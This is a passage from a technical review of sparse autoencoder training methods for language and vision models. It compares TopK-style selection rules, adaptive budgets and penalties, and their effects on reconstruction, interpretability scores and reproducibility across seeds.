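HierarchicalTopK, the method that Balagansky and colleagues propose, extends this idea to every budget from 1 to a maximum K. Let x̂ⱼ be the reconstruction from a token's j largest activations. The loss is the average squared error over all the budgets:

loss = (1/K) × sum of ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖² for j = 1, 2, …, K

The latent with the largest activation contributes to all K reconstructions, and the one ranked K contributes to only one. Training therefore favours latents that reconstruct the input well when only the top few are used.

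For example, suppose x = (2, 0) and K = 2. One SAE uses two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 1.25. Together they reconstruct x exactly, but either one alone leaves a squared error of 1.56. Another SAE uses a single latent with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2. An ordinary TopK loss with k = 2 is zero for both SAEs. The HierarchicalTopK loss is 0.78 for the first and zero for the second.

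Computing all K reconstructions adds little work because each one adds a single latent to the one before. In a timing test with K = 128, a training step with the new loss took 10.05 milliseconds, about 1% longer than the 9.92 milliseconds for Balagansky and colleagues' own optimised TopK code. OpenAI's TopK code took 10.48 milliseconds.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 65,536 latents and one billion tokens of web text. A single HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 explained at least as much variance as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with k = 32, 64 and 128. It also matched or beat JumpReLU SAEs trained with different penalty coefficients. Unlike with Multi-TopK, the flexibility did not seem to make reconstruction worse at the budgets Balagansky and colleagues compared. They did not report a direct comparison with Multi-TopK, however, and the two methods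 were tested on different models and against different baselines.

Training on only the budgets 1, 8, 16 and so on up to 128 gave results indistinguishable from training on every budget. Training on only 1, 64 and 128 made reconstruction noticeably worse at smaller budgets but better above 128.

BatchTopK also performed well at budgets larger than the one used in training, and it kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the varying number of latents per token during training, which gives BatchTopK some exposure to larger budgets. The overfitting that Gao and colleagues found in TopK therefore doesn't fully apply to BatchTopK.

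### What happens to the latents

Lowering k after training affects some latents much more than others, because it removes each token's weakest activations first. A latent whose activations are usually among the weakest may almost stop firing. Balagansky and colleagues counted "almost dead" latents, which fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. With k = 128, TopK, BatchTopK and HierarchicalTopK SAEs had similar numbers of them. When k fell to 64 and 32, HierarchicalTopK had significantly fewer than the other two.

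Some increase is unavoidable, since reducing k from 128 to 32 cuts the average firing rate by a factor of four. But the losses leave a TopK SAE running at a lower k with a working dictionary smaller than its nominal size. This may partly explain why it reconstructs worse than an SAE trained for that k.

Changing k or the threshold after training doesn't change the decoder directions. If training with too small a k has mixed several features into one latent, raising k afterwards lets more latents fire but can't separate the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments showed that good reconstruction isn't evidence against such mixing.

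Balagansky and colleagues measured interpretability with an automated score of how well a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. The HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at L0 = 128 as at L0 = 32, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with k = 128 tended to score lower than those trained with k = 32. The HierarchicalTopK SAE also had more latents with large activations, which Balagansky and colleagues suggest may explain its scores. They acknowledge that automated scores are only a proxy for human judgement and that they tested one language model on one dataset.

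A latent can also be easy to describe and still combine several of the model's features, as the "blue square" latent does. HierarchicalTopK might make such latents more likely, because its loss includes many very small budgets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 at this layer is 200 to 250. If that is roughly right for 65,536 latents too, all 128 budgets in the loss are too small, and each would push the SAE towards mixing correlated features. Balagansky and colleagues did not train a HierarchicalTopK SAE on synthetic data, where they could have compared its latents with the true features.

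## Tests of other ways to share out the budget

If tokens differ in how many features they contain, a sparse autoencoder needs a rule for how many latents each token gets. TopK gives every token the same number, which Gao and colleagues already regarded as a limitation. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across the batch, which can favour input vectors with large norms and latents with large values. Later methods have tried quotas for latents, trained predictors and budgets that can shift between layers.

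### A quota for each latent

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats selection as matching tokens to latents. A batch of n tokens has a budget of n × k matches, and each match makes one latent active on one token. TopK gives every token k matches. Mutual Choice is the same rule as BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at about the same time. Feature Choice gives each latent a quota of tokens and makes it active on the tokens where its pre-activation is largest.

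The table shows pre-activations for three tokens and three latents, with a budget of three matches.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

TopK with k = 1 keeps latent 1 on every token, so latents 2 and 3 get no gradient. Mutual Choice keeps 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0, so token B has no active latents and latent 3 doesn't fire. Feature Choice with a quota of one token per latent keeps 5.0 and 4.0 on A and 0.6 on B, so every latent fires. If the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the total squared error is 18.99 for TopK, 6.99 for Mutual Choice and 15.63 for Feature Choice. Feature Choice never compares one latent's values with another's, so a latent with large values can't use up the other latents' share of the budget. But here it keeps latent 3's 0.6 on B instead of latent 1's 3.0 on C.

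Equal quotas also ignore the fact that some features are much more common than others. Ayonrinde found that firing rates in the SAEs released by Gao and colleagues fall with rank roughly as word frequencies do, and he set the quotas to match:

quota of the latent ranked i ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

With his fitted values for GPT-2 Small, α = 1 and β = 6.8, the most active latent gets about 129 times as many tokens as the one ranked 1,000th. These quotas raise loss recovered by more than 10% compared with equal quotas.

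A latent counts as "dying" if it is among the least active quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the same curve predicts for its rank. An auxiliary loss similar to AuxK trains these latents on the reconstruction error before they die.

Ayonrinde trained Mutual Choice SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with both auxiliary losses, then fine-tuned some of them with Feature Choice and no auxiliary loss. Both versions recovered more of the model's loss than TopK at the same sparsity. Because Mutual Choice selects latents the same way BatchTopK does, its result is mainly further evidence that BatchTopK beats TopK. Ayonrinde did not compare Feature Choice with plain BatchTopK.

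The claim that Feature Choice leaves no dead latents needs qualifying. With about 6,000 latents, TopK had none either. Ayonrinde also lists 0% dead latents for dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million, but his experimental setup covers dictionaries of at most 24,576. At k = 32, a batch would need at least 500,000 tokens for all 16 million latents to fire, and his standard batches had 1,536. A quota also makes a latent fire on its highest-scoring token even when its concept is absent from the batch, so a latent can count as live without having learned anything useful.

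### Large activations that crowd out small ones

Oozeer and Prakash propose Sampled-SAE to counter the activation lottery, in which rare latents with very large activations are selected over frequent ones with moderate activations. The method scores each latent over the whole batch, keeps the k × ℓ latents with the highest scores, and runs BatchTopK on those alone. At ℓ = 1, the entire batch is limited to k latents. When k × ℓ equals the size of the dictionary, the method is ordinary BatchTopK. Oozeer and Prakash tried scores based on the L2 norm, squared L2 norm and entropy of a latent's activations, with random selection as a control.

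The autoencoders were trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with 25 million tokens. With ℓ between 3 and 5, the norm-based scores gave better sparse probing results than BatchTopK and reduced absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and a better trade-off between error and automated interpretability scores. No value of ℓ was best on every measure.

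With the filter, two to three times as many latents fired on more than 10% of tokens as with BatchTopK. Oozeer and Prakash take this as evidence that BatchTopK underuses frequent latents, but the filter makes the result almost inevitable. If k × ℓ latents share n × k activations, each fires on an average of 1/ℓ of the batch's tokens, or 20% at ℓ = 5. Unless this pool of latents changes a lot between batches, many of them will fire on more than 10% of tokens whether or not they represent useful features.

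The scores also don't clearly favour frequent latents. Oozeer and Prakash say that the L2 norm ranks a latent firing at 10 on half the samples above one firing at 100 on 5%. The mean squares are 0.5 × 10² = 50 and 0.05 × 100² = 500, so the rare latent ranks higher. Squaring the L2 norm doesn't change the order of the latents, so the norm and its square should select the same pool. Any difference between their results probably comes from variation between runs or implementation details.

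Oozeer and Prakash designed a synthetic test of crowding, with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions that differed in frequency and strength. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance. Sampled-SAE did substantially worse, and they were still trying to stabilize its training, so they had not yet measured which features each method recovered. Crowding remains a plausible risk, but neither experiment isolates it as the cause of a failure in BatchTopK.

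### Predicting how many latents a token needs

A separate predictor could set k from the input before any selection takes place. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, base this prediction on the difficulty of the text. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated passages from 0 to 10 on vocabulary, sentence structure, density of concepts and three other qualities. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, to predict the combined rating from the activation at a passage's last token. With a predicted rating c, the budget is

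k = 20 + 300 / (1 + exp(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

A passage with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets 95 latents, and one with 9.19 gets 298. On Pythia-70M, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.72. It was higher in larger models, reaching 0.81 at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B.

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK had lower error than seven other designs, including BatchTopK, at similar sparsity. They compared the designs on eight language models, using SAEs with 16,384 latents. But they trained each SAE on only 250,000 activations, one from each passage, which is about 122 training steps at their batch size of 2,048. SAE training normally uses hundreds of millions of tokens, so the result may show which design learns fastest at the start, and the ranking could change with longer training.

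Their own settings experiment also casts doubt on the explanation for the gain. On Gemma 2 2B, they varied how steeply the budget rises with predicted difficulty:

| Steepness | Range of k on test passages | Average k | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Widening the range barely changes the variance explained, even though the average budget grows by 44 latents. If giving difficult passages more latents were important, the wider range should have improved it. In a separate test that raised the upper limit on k, increasing the average from 214 to 313 added 2.5 percentage points, so 44 extra latents alone might have added about one. Yao and colleagues present the flat result as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests that an almost constant budget would reconstruct about as well. The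 absolute figures are uncertain too, because another of their tables gives 80% for what appears to be the same setting as the 74.3% result.

A difficulty rating is an indirect measure of how many features a token contains, because it describes a passage of about a thousand tokens, while the SAE reconstructs the activation at a single token. A passage that is hard to read, such as a legal contract, can still contain simple tokens such as commas.

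*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) avoids ratings by training the predictor on the reconstruction itself. A small neural network reads the activation x and outputs a budget k̂ between zero and twice the target k. TopK gives k̂ no gradient, because a budget of 32.1 selects the same latents as a budget of 32. For most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each latent's activation by a weight between 0 and 1. Larger activations get larger weights, and the weights sum to k̂. A small increase in k̂ then raises the weights and changes the reconstruction error, so the predictor can learn whether a token benefits from a larger budget.

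Without a cost, the predictor would ask for as many latents as possible. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the average budget, written here as k̄:

λ × (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(β(k̄ − k)))

With β = 5 and λ = 1, the values used for Gemma 2 2B and CLIP, the penalty is almost zero when the average number of active latents is one below the target, and rises by nearly 1 per latent once the average is one above. Because the penalty depends only on the average, training can shift active latents from tokens that gain little from them to tokens that gain more. BatchTopK also shifts active latents between tokens, but uses pre-activation size to estimate the gain.

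The soft weights let the SAE exceed the intended budget by storing information in many latents with tiny weights. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues freeze the predictor near the end of training and switch to ordinary TopK, with k̂ rounded to a whole number for each input.

They report the L0 that each trained SAE reached, which allows a fairer comparison than the target k alone. The table gives results for SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The absorption score is the average fraction of a concept's signal that other latents have taken over, so lower is better.

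| Target k | L0, BatchTopK / SoftSAE | Variance explained, BatchTopK / SoftSAE | Absorption, BatchTopK / SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 / 18.0 | 83.1% / 82.1% | 0.317 / 0.299 |
| 40 | 38.3 / 36.7 | 85.7% / 84.6% | 0.267 / 0.226 |
| 80 | 75.6 / 74.4 | 88.2% / 87.4% | 0.116 / 0.093 |
| 160 | 150.6 / 152.7 | 90.4% / 89.1% | 0.064 / 0.038 |
| 320 | 302.3 / 302.4 | 92.8% / 92.0% | 0.072 / 0.029 |

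In the last row, the two methods have almost the same L0, but SoftSAE leaves 11% more variance unexplained. At k = 160, SoftSAE uses slightly more latents than BatchTopK and still reconstructs worse. Stępień and colleagues say that SoftSAE slightly outperforms BatchTopK on CLIP, a model that represents images and text, but their detailed results don't support this. At k = 60, for example, BatchTopK explained 86.7% of the variance with 61.9 latents, and SoftSAE explained 86.5% with 62.6.

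SoftSAE's absorption scores are better in every row. On two tests of how well latents separate concepts, it scored higher than BatchTopK on both at k = 320 (0.250 against 0.062 on one of them) but lower on both at k = 80. These are single values without error bars, from a benchmark whose scores Chanin found to be noisy.

On images, the learned budgets look sensible. A picture of a bird against a plain sky gets few latents, while crowded scenes and pictures containing text get many. But covering parts of a complex image with solid black rectangles reduced the budget less than blurring or smoothly filling those parts. Stępień and colleagues conclude that the predictor partly treats sharp artificial edges as information, so a larger budget does not always mean more concepts.

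### Moving the budget between layers

An MLP block is the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, so researchers can use it in place of the block when they trace how a model computes an answer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

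When there are several layers to reconstruct, a fixed budget per layer has the same weakness as a fixed budget per token. *Cross-Layer TopK* pools a token's latents from all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, with the same total for every token. A latent's score is its pre-activation multiplied by the combined norm of its decoder vectors for the later layers, because these vectors don't all have unit norm.

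The experiment used the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents per token across all layers. In the baseline, every layer got ten active latents, and unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. With pooling, layer 16 received an average of 14.4 latents and the last layer only 0.9. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Overall unexplained variance fell from 27.64% to 27.07%, a relative reduction of about 2%.

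The benefit for tracing computations was somewhat larger. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the model's prediction passes only through latents and not the transcoder's errors. It rose from 0.577 to 0.617 across 100 prompts.

Comparing Cross-Layer TopK with a BatchTopK version that pools over tokens as well as layers gives a rough estimate of how much sharing the budget between tokens helps once layers already share it. During training, the BatchTopK version's error was only 0.09 points below Cross-Layer TopK's validation error. When thresholds replaced batch selection, its error was about two points higher than Cross-Layer TopK's, but its L0 was also a fifth lower. The paper's fitted trend, in which error is proportional to k^−0.13, predicts that the same cut in L0 would raise Cross-Layer TopK's error by about 0.8 points, so unequal sparsity would account for roughly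 two-fifths of the gap.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the upward bias in the thresholds. The paper estimates each latent's threshold only from batches in which that latent fired. Because latents tend to fire in bursts, these are the batches in which the latent was most active. The bias is worst for rare latents. Plain BatchTopK avoids this problem because it uses a single global threshold, and some latent fires in every batch. The result therefore supports preferring Cross-Layer TopK in transcoders, but not abandoning BatchTopK in ordinary SAEs.

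### Adding a penalty back to TopK

The methods so far change how many latents a token or layer gets. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) instead keeps TopK's fixed k and penalizes the activations before selection. It tests two penalties separately on SAEs trained on image embeddings.

The off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on the positive activations that TopK discards. If a token's activations are 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.6 and k = 2, the penalty is 1.4. It pushes the two smaller values towards zero but doesn't apply to the selected ones, so it doesn't directly shrink them.

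The ratio penalty divides the L1 norm of the activations by their L2 norm. It equals 1 when only one latent is active and 2 when four are equally active. Doubling every activation doesn't change it, so training can't lower it simply by scaling them all down. The penalty favours codes in which a few latents carry most of the signal.

Both penalties skip latents that TopK doesn't select for any input in the batch. Without this exception, they would push down latents that have no reconstruction gradient to push them back up. In a single-seed test of the off-support penalty on CLIP with k = 32, removing the exception increased the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

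The main experiments covered three vision models, two image collections and k = 32, 64 and 128, with three seeds each. They measured monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, giving more weight to strong activations. These are the results for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at k = 32:

| Vision model | Monosemanticity, TopK | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
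|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the vision model. Reconstruction stayed about the same with the off-support penalty and improved slightly with the ratio penalty. On the supervised ViT, the ratio penalty raised the variance explained from 77.6% to 80.0%. Halving k can also raise monosemanticity. For TopK on this model, reducing k from 64 to 32 raised monosemanticity from 0.239 to 0.346 but lowered the variance explained from 80.8% to 77.6%.

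The penalties also reduce TopK's overfitting to its training k. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, TopK's error rose again, while the error with either penalty stayed nearly flat. This makes sense for the off-support penalty, because the additional latents are close to zero and contribute little. The ratio penalty also reduced the error when they kept fewer latents than in training.

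These gains require another search over λ. For each setting, Jacquier and colleagues chose the λ with the highest monosemanticity on validation data among those that kept reconstruction at least as good as the baseline's. Plain TopK had no comparable search, so the procedure somewhat favours the penalties, although monosemanticity improved over a broad range of λ in the setting they plotted.

An ordinary L1 penalty on all the activations damaged reconstruction much faster as λ increased, and its best monosemanticity was lower. The case against L1 therefore still holds for the latents that TopK keeps, but the argument for having no penalty at all is weaker. TopK doesn't need a penalty to control L0, but without one the loss doesn't discourage unselected latents from responding weakly to unrelated inputs. Here λ can be tuned for interpretability while k still limits the number of active latents.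 Whether this would help BatchTopK is unknown, since Jacquier and colleagues leave that to future work. Under BatchTopK, lowering a latent's weak responses could also change how many latents each token gets.

### Gains over plain BatchTopK

The table compares each method's reconstruction with BatchTopK's and lists the main settings it adds beyond k and AuxK.

| Method | Reconstruction compared with BatchTopK | Added settings |
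|---|---|---|
| Mutual Choice | Same selection rule | Frequency curve, second auxiliary loss |
| Feature Choice | Not compared | Quota curve |
| Sampled-SAE | Worse | ℓ, scoring rule |
| AdaptiveK | Better after very short training | L1 coefficient, probe loss weights, range and steepness of k |
| SoftSAE | Worse at matched L0 | λ, β, maximum k, softness of selection |
| Cross-Layer TopK | Better, with more active latents | None |
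| TopK with a penalty | Not compared | λ |

Three of these methods bring back a penalty coefficient. AdaptiveK applies an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.005 to the selected activations, which can cause shrinkage again. SoftSAE's λ helps determine L0, but the penalty contains a target, and the trained SAEs came within about 10% of it. SoftSAE also took six hours to train on Gemma 2 2B instead of two and a half, and Stępień and colleagues ran an extensive automated search to choose its settings.

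No method here has shown a large reconstruction gain over BatchTopK in ordinary SAEs at equal average L0 after full-length training. The SoftSAE paper has the closest test, and BatchTopK reconstructs better in it. The researchers who proposed each method also produced its results, and only Jacquier and colleagues average their main results over several seeds. The improvements in absorption and monosemanticity are more promising, and these depend on what the latents represent as well as how many each token gets.

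## Interpretability tests at different sparsity levels

Scores for absorption and monosemanticity depend on L0 as well as on the SAE's design. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small with different dictionary sizes and values of k to see how k affects latent quality. They scored the latents with single-latent probes, simple explanations and ablations, and the best k differed between these measures.

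### Probes, n-gram explanations and ablations

The probes find the best single latent for each of the 61 classification tasks described earlier. Each probe takes the latent's pre-activation as input, so it also uses responses too weak for TopK to select. As k rose, the scores improved and then got worse.

To explain latents, Gao and colleagues used a version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes each latent with short token patterns called n-grams. N2G takes up to 16 texts that activate the latent and cuts each to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding, one at a time. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.

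An explanation's recall is the share of the latent's activations that its patterns predict, and its precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. High recall alone can be misleading. In earlier work on automated explanations, one latent activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well because it covered all of those cases, but it also matched many texts that did not activate the latent.

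The ablation test removes one latent at one token and records how the model's logits change at that position and later ones, 16 in all. Logits are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the test first subtracts the median change at each position. It then computes

share of logits affected = (L1 norm of the changes ÷ their L2 norm)² ÷ number of changes

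If a removal changes one of four logits by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is (4/4)²/4 = 0.25. If it changes all four by 1, up or down, the result is (4/2)²/4 = 1. The measure depends only on how widely the effect spreads, not on its size. Latents scored 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for single entries of the residual stream and about 64% for random changes. Larger k gave sparser effects, except at k = 512, where the trend reversed.

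N2G explanations were generally better with a smaller k. A small k keeps only a latent's strongest activations, which are more likely to share an obvious trigger such as a particular phrase. A larger k also keeps weaker activations that a few token patterns can't cover. Broad concepts such as sentiment may need those weaker activations, which would help explain why probes work better with a larger k. Too small a k can also mix several features into one latent, as in the synthetic experiments, and removing that latent could affect predictions related to all of them. Gao and colleagues did not test these possible reasons.

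The measures also rank layers differently. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, earlier layers had better n-gram explanations, while later layers had better probe scores and sparser effects. Token patterns probably describe early layers well because activations there are closer to the input text. N2G can't express more abstract concepts, so a latent with a low N2G score may still be meaningful.

Gao and colleagues also tested explanation quality and reconstruction together. They replaced each latent's activation with the value its n-gram patterns predicted, decoded the result and ran the rest of GPT-2 Small on the output. The model's loss was lower with larger dictionaries and smaller k. With real activations, a larger k improves reconstruction over this range, so errors in the predicted activations must have outweighed the benefit of having more active latents.

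### Dense latents near the activation dimension

These trends break down as k approaches 768, the dimension of GPT-2 Small's activations, and the dense latents described earlier appear. Gao and colleagues looked for them by averaging the firing rates of the 768 densest latents and dividing by L0. The result would be 1/768 if only those latents fired, and 1/n if all n latents in a larger dictionary fired equally often.

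At k = 512, many latents were dense, probe scores and ablation sparsity were worse, and Gao and colleagues found the latents noticeably harder to interpret by eye. But n-gram explanations seemed to improve in the smallest dictionary. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so even a broad pattern often matches where it fires. The explanation test records only whether a latent fires, not how strongly, which makes dense latents look easier to explain than they are.

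Some dense latents have a clear meaning. Across differently trained SAEs on layer 8, the densest latent fired on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text. The next fired on about 35% and was more active earlier. A third responded strongly to the first position, but also fired weakly at many other positions with no apparent pattern. A latent for repetitive text fired on about 20% of tokens.

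The latents for the first position and for repetition each had a counterpart with nearly the opposite decoder direction. The less active latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that these counterparts cancel unwanted activations of the denser latents, which would make them a symptom of imperfect training.

### TopK and ReLU latents

At the same dictionary size and similar L0, the recall of N2G explanations was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. Precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times ReLU's, but the F1 score was higher.

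Gao and colleagues interpret the higher recall as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Suppose a ReLU latent fires on 50 occurrences of a phrase and weakly on 50 unrelated tokens. An explanation that finds 45 of the occurrences has a recall of 45%. If TopK removes 40 of the weak activations, the same explanation has a recall of 75%. Applying a threshold to the ReLU SAE after training might remove some of the same activations.

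TopK also generally had better probe scores than ReLU at equal L0. The probes read pre-activations, so removing weak responses can't directly explain this result. Training with TopK must have produced encoder directions that predict the labels better. Both kinds of SAE did much better than single entries of the residual stream, but Gao and colleagues call the probe measure "quite noisy".

### SAEBench scores across L0

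SAEBench covers a wider range of tests. Karvonen and colleagues focus on the SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the L0 range in which SAEs tended to score best on each test.

| Test | What it measures | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a latent fires | Often low |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent predicts a label | Moderate |
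| Spurious correlation removal | How well removing a few latents stops a profession classifier from using gender | Moderate |
| Absorption | How much of a concept's signal other latents have taken over | High |
| RAVEL | How well editing latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language | High |
| Targeted probe perturbation | How far removing one concept's latents harms its own classifier more than others | High |
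| Loss recovered | How well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions | High |

An eighth test measures how well an SAE can help remove dangerous biology knowledge from the model. The test was meaningful on only one of the available question sets, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others.

The results broadly agree with those on GPT-2 Small. A low L0 helps with simple explanations, and a higher one helps separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. That range is below the probing peak near 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, and RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation did best above 400.

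Absorption can distort a latent when an SAE can use only a few latents per token. For example, an SAE could represent the token "snake" with one latent for snakes and another for words that start with S. It can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the snake latent and turning the general latent off on that token. The general latent then fires on most words that start with S but misses "snake" for no obvious reason.

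To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each first letter and use its direction as the true feature. They identify the main latents for the letter with sparse probing. If those latents don't account for all of the letter's signal on a token, the score is

absorption = A ÷ (A + M)

where M is the main latents' contribution along the classifier's direction and A is the contribution of other latents that point partly the same way. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 0.5 and the snake latent contributes 1.5, absorption is 0.75. The final score averages over all the tokens that the classifier gets right. With the benchmark's settings, any other latent with a positive contribution counts towards A, so part of the score may come from chance overlap.

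A larger k reduces the need to use fewer active latents, which fits BatchTopK's lower absorption scores at larger k in the SoftSAE experiments. Wider dictionaries increase absorption because they have room for more specific latents. For TopK and BatchTopK, increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved automated interpretability and reconstruction but made absorption worse.

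TopK and BatchTopK both beat ReLU on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The paper's text ranks the two against each other only on reconstruction, where BatchTopK's lead mostly disappears above an L0 of 100. On single-latent probing, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best overall scores, contrary to the GPT-2 Small result. All the designs scored within a narrow range on this test, so the change in ranking may not mean much.

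*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAE designs by probing on 113 classification datasets, including TopK and BatchTopK SAEs from the SAEBench collection. Each classifier used 16 latents, and each design was compared at its best L0. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. The noise that Chanin found in SAEBench scores is another reason not to rely on small differences.

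### SAE probes against simpler classifiers

A latent can outperform a single entry of the residual stream and still be less useful than a classifier trained on the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 9B, using JumpReLU SAEs. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and two other methods applied to the original activations.

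Their main test imitates a practitioner choosing among methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as an extra option. With balanced classes and plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or one class was rare.

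Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression when labels were noisy and when the type of text changed. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases. They also replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs, so the findings aren't limited to JumpReLU SAEs.

The choice of baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When both used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use each latent's maximum over all tokens, while the baselines still used only the last token, raised this share to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to.

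Higher L0 gave better SAE probes, while dictionary size had little effect. The main experiments therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each width, so a very low L0 doesn't explain the negative result. But probing is only one use for an SAE, and it requires labels for a concept the researcher already has in mind.

Latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues find problems in the datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. Another separated human writing from AI writing mainly by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers made the same discoveries with ordinary logistic regression by looking at its strongest responses. The latents still had a practical advantage, since existing tools provide descriptions and example texts for them.

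### Dictionaries from different random seeds

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, training it again from a different random start should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two TopK SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

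They paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, about 30% were.

Many latents remain unmatched even when more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would remain unmatched. Some latents therefore seem to appear in nearly every run, while others depend heavily on the random initialization.

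Larger dictionaries and larger k both reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because it becomes less common as k rises, even as the disagreement grows. Raising k can improve probe scores but also make the dictionary less reproducible, which complicates the case for a larger k.

TopK dictionaries were less stable than ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs were also more stable than TopK. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found a difference in the same direction as earlier work, which had reported that ReLU SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents between seeds. But the SAEs in the earlier work had smaller dictionaries, so the gap between 90% and 42% is not a fair estimate of TopK's effect. TopK may depend more on the random initialization because only selected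 latents get a reconstruction gradient, so small differences in early rankings can grow during training.

More agreement between seeds doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE has found the right features, because two runs with the same penalty could learn the same distorted directions. In Bal's experiments on a toy network, TopK recovered more of the known features than L1 when L0 was low.

Latents that appear in only one SAE can also be easy to interpret. One in the first Pythia SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 at predicting when it fired, compared with an average of 0.72. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but an interpretable latent can still be missing from one SAE, so failing to find a concept there is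 weak evidence that the language model doesn't represent it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders

The sparsity rule can also affect conclusions about how two models differ. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two or more sets of activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. Each latent has one activation f but two decoder directions, d_base for the original model and d_chat for the chat model. If d_base has length zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction, so earlier researchers treated it as a concept that chat training had introduced.

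An L1 penalty makes this inference unreliable. The usual penalty for a latent is

λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

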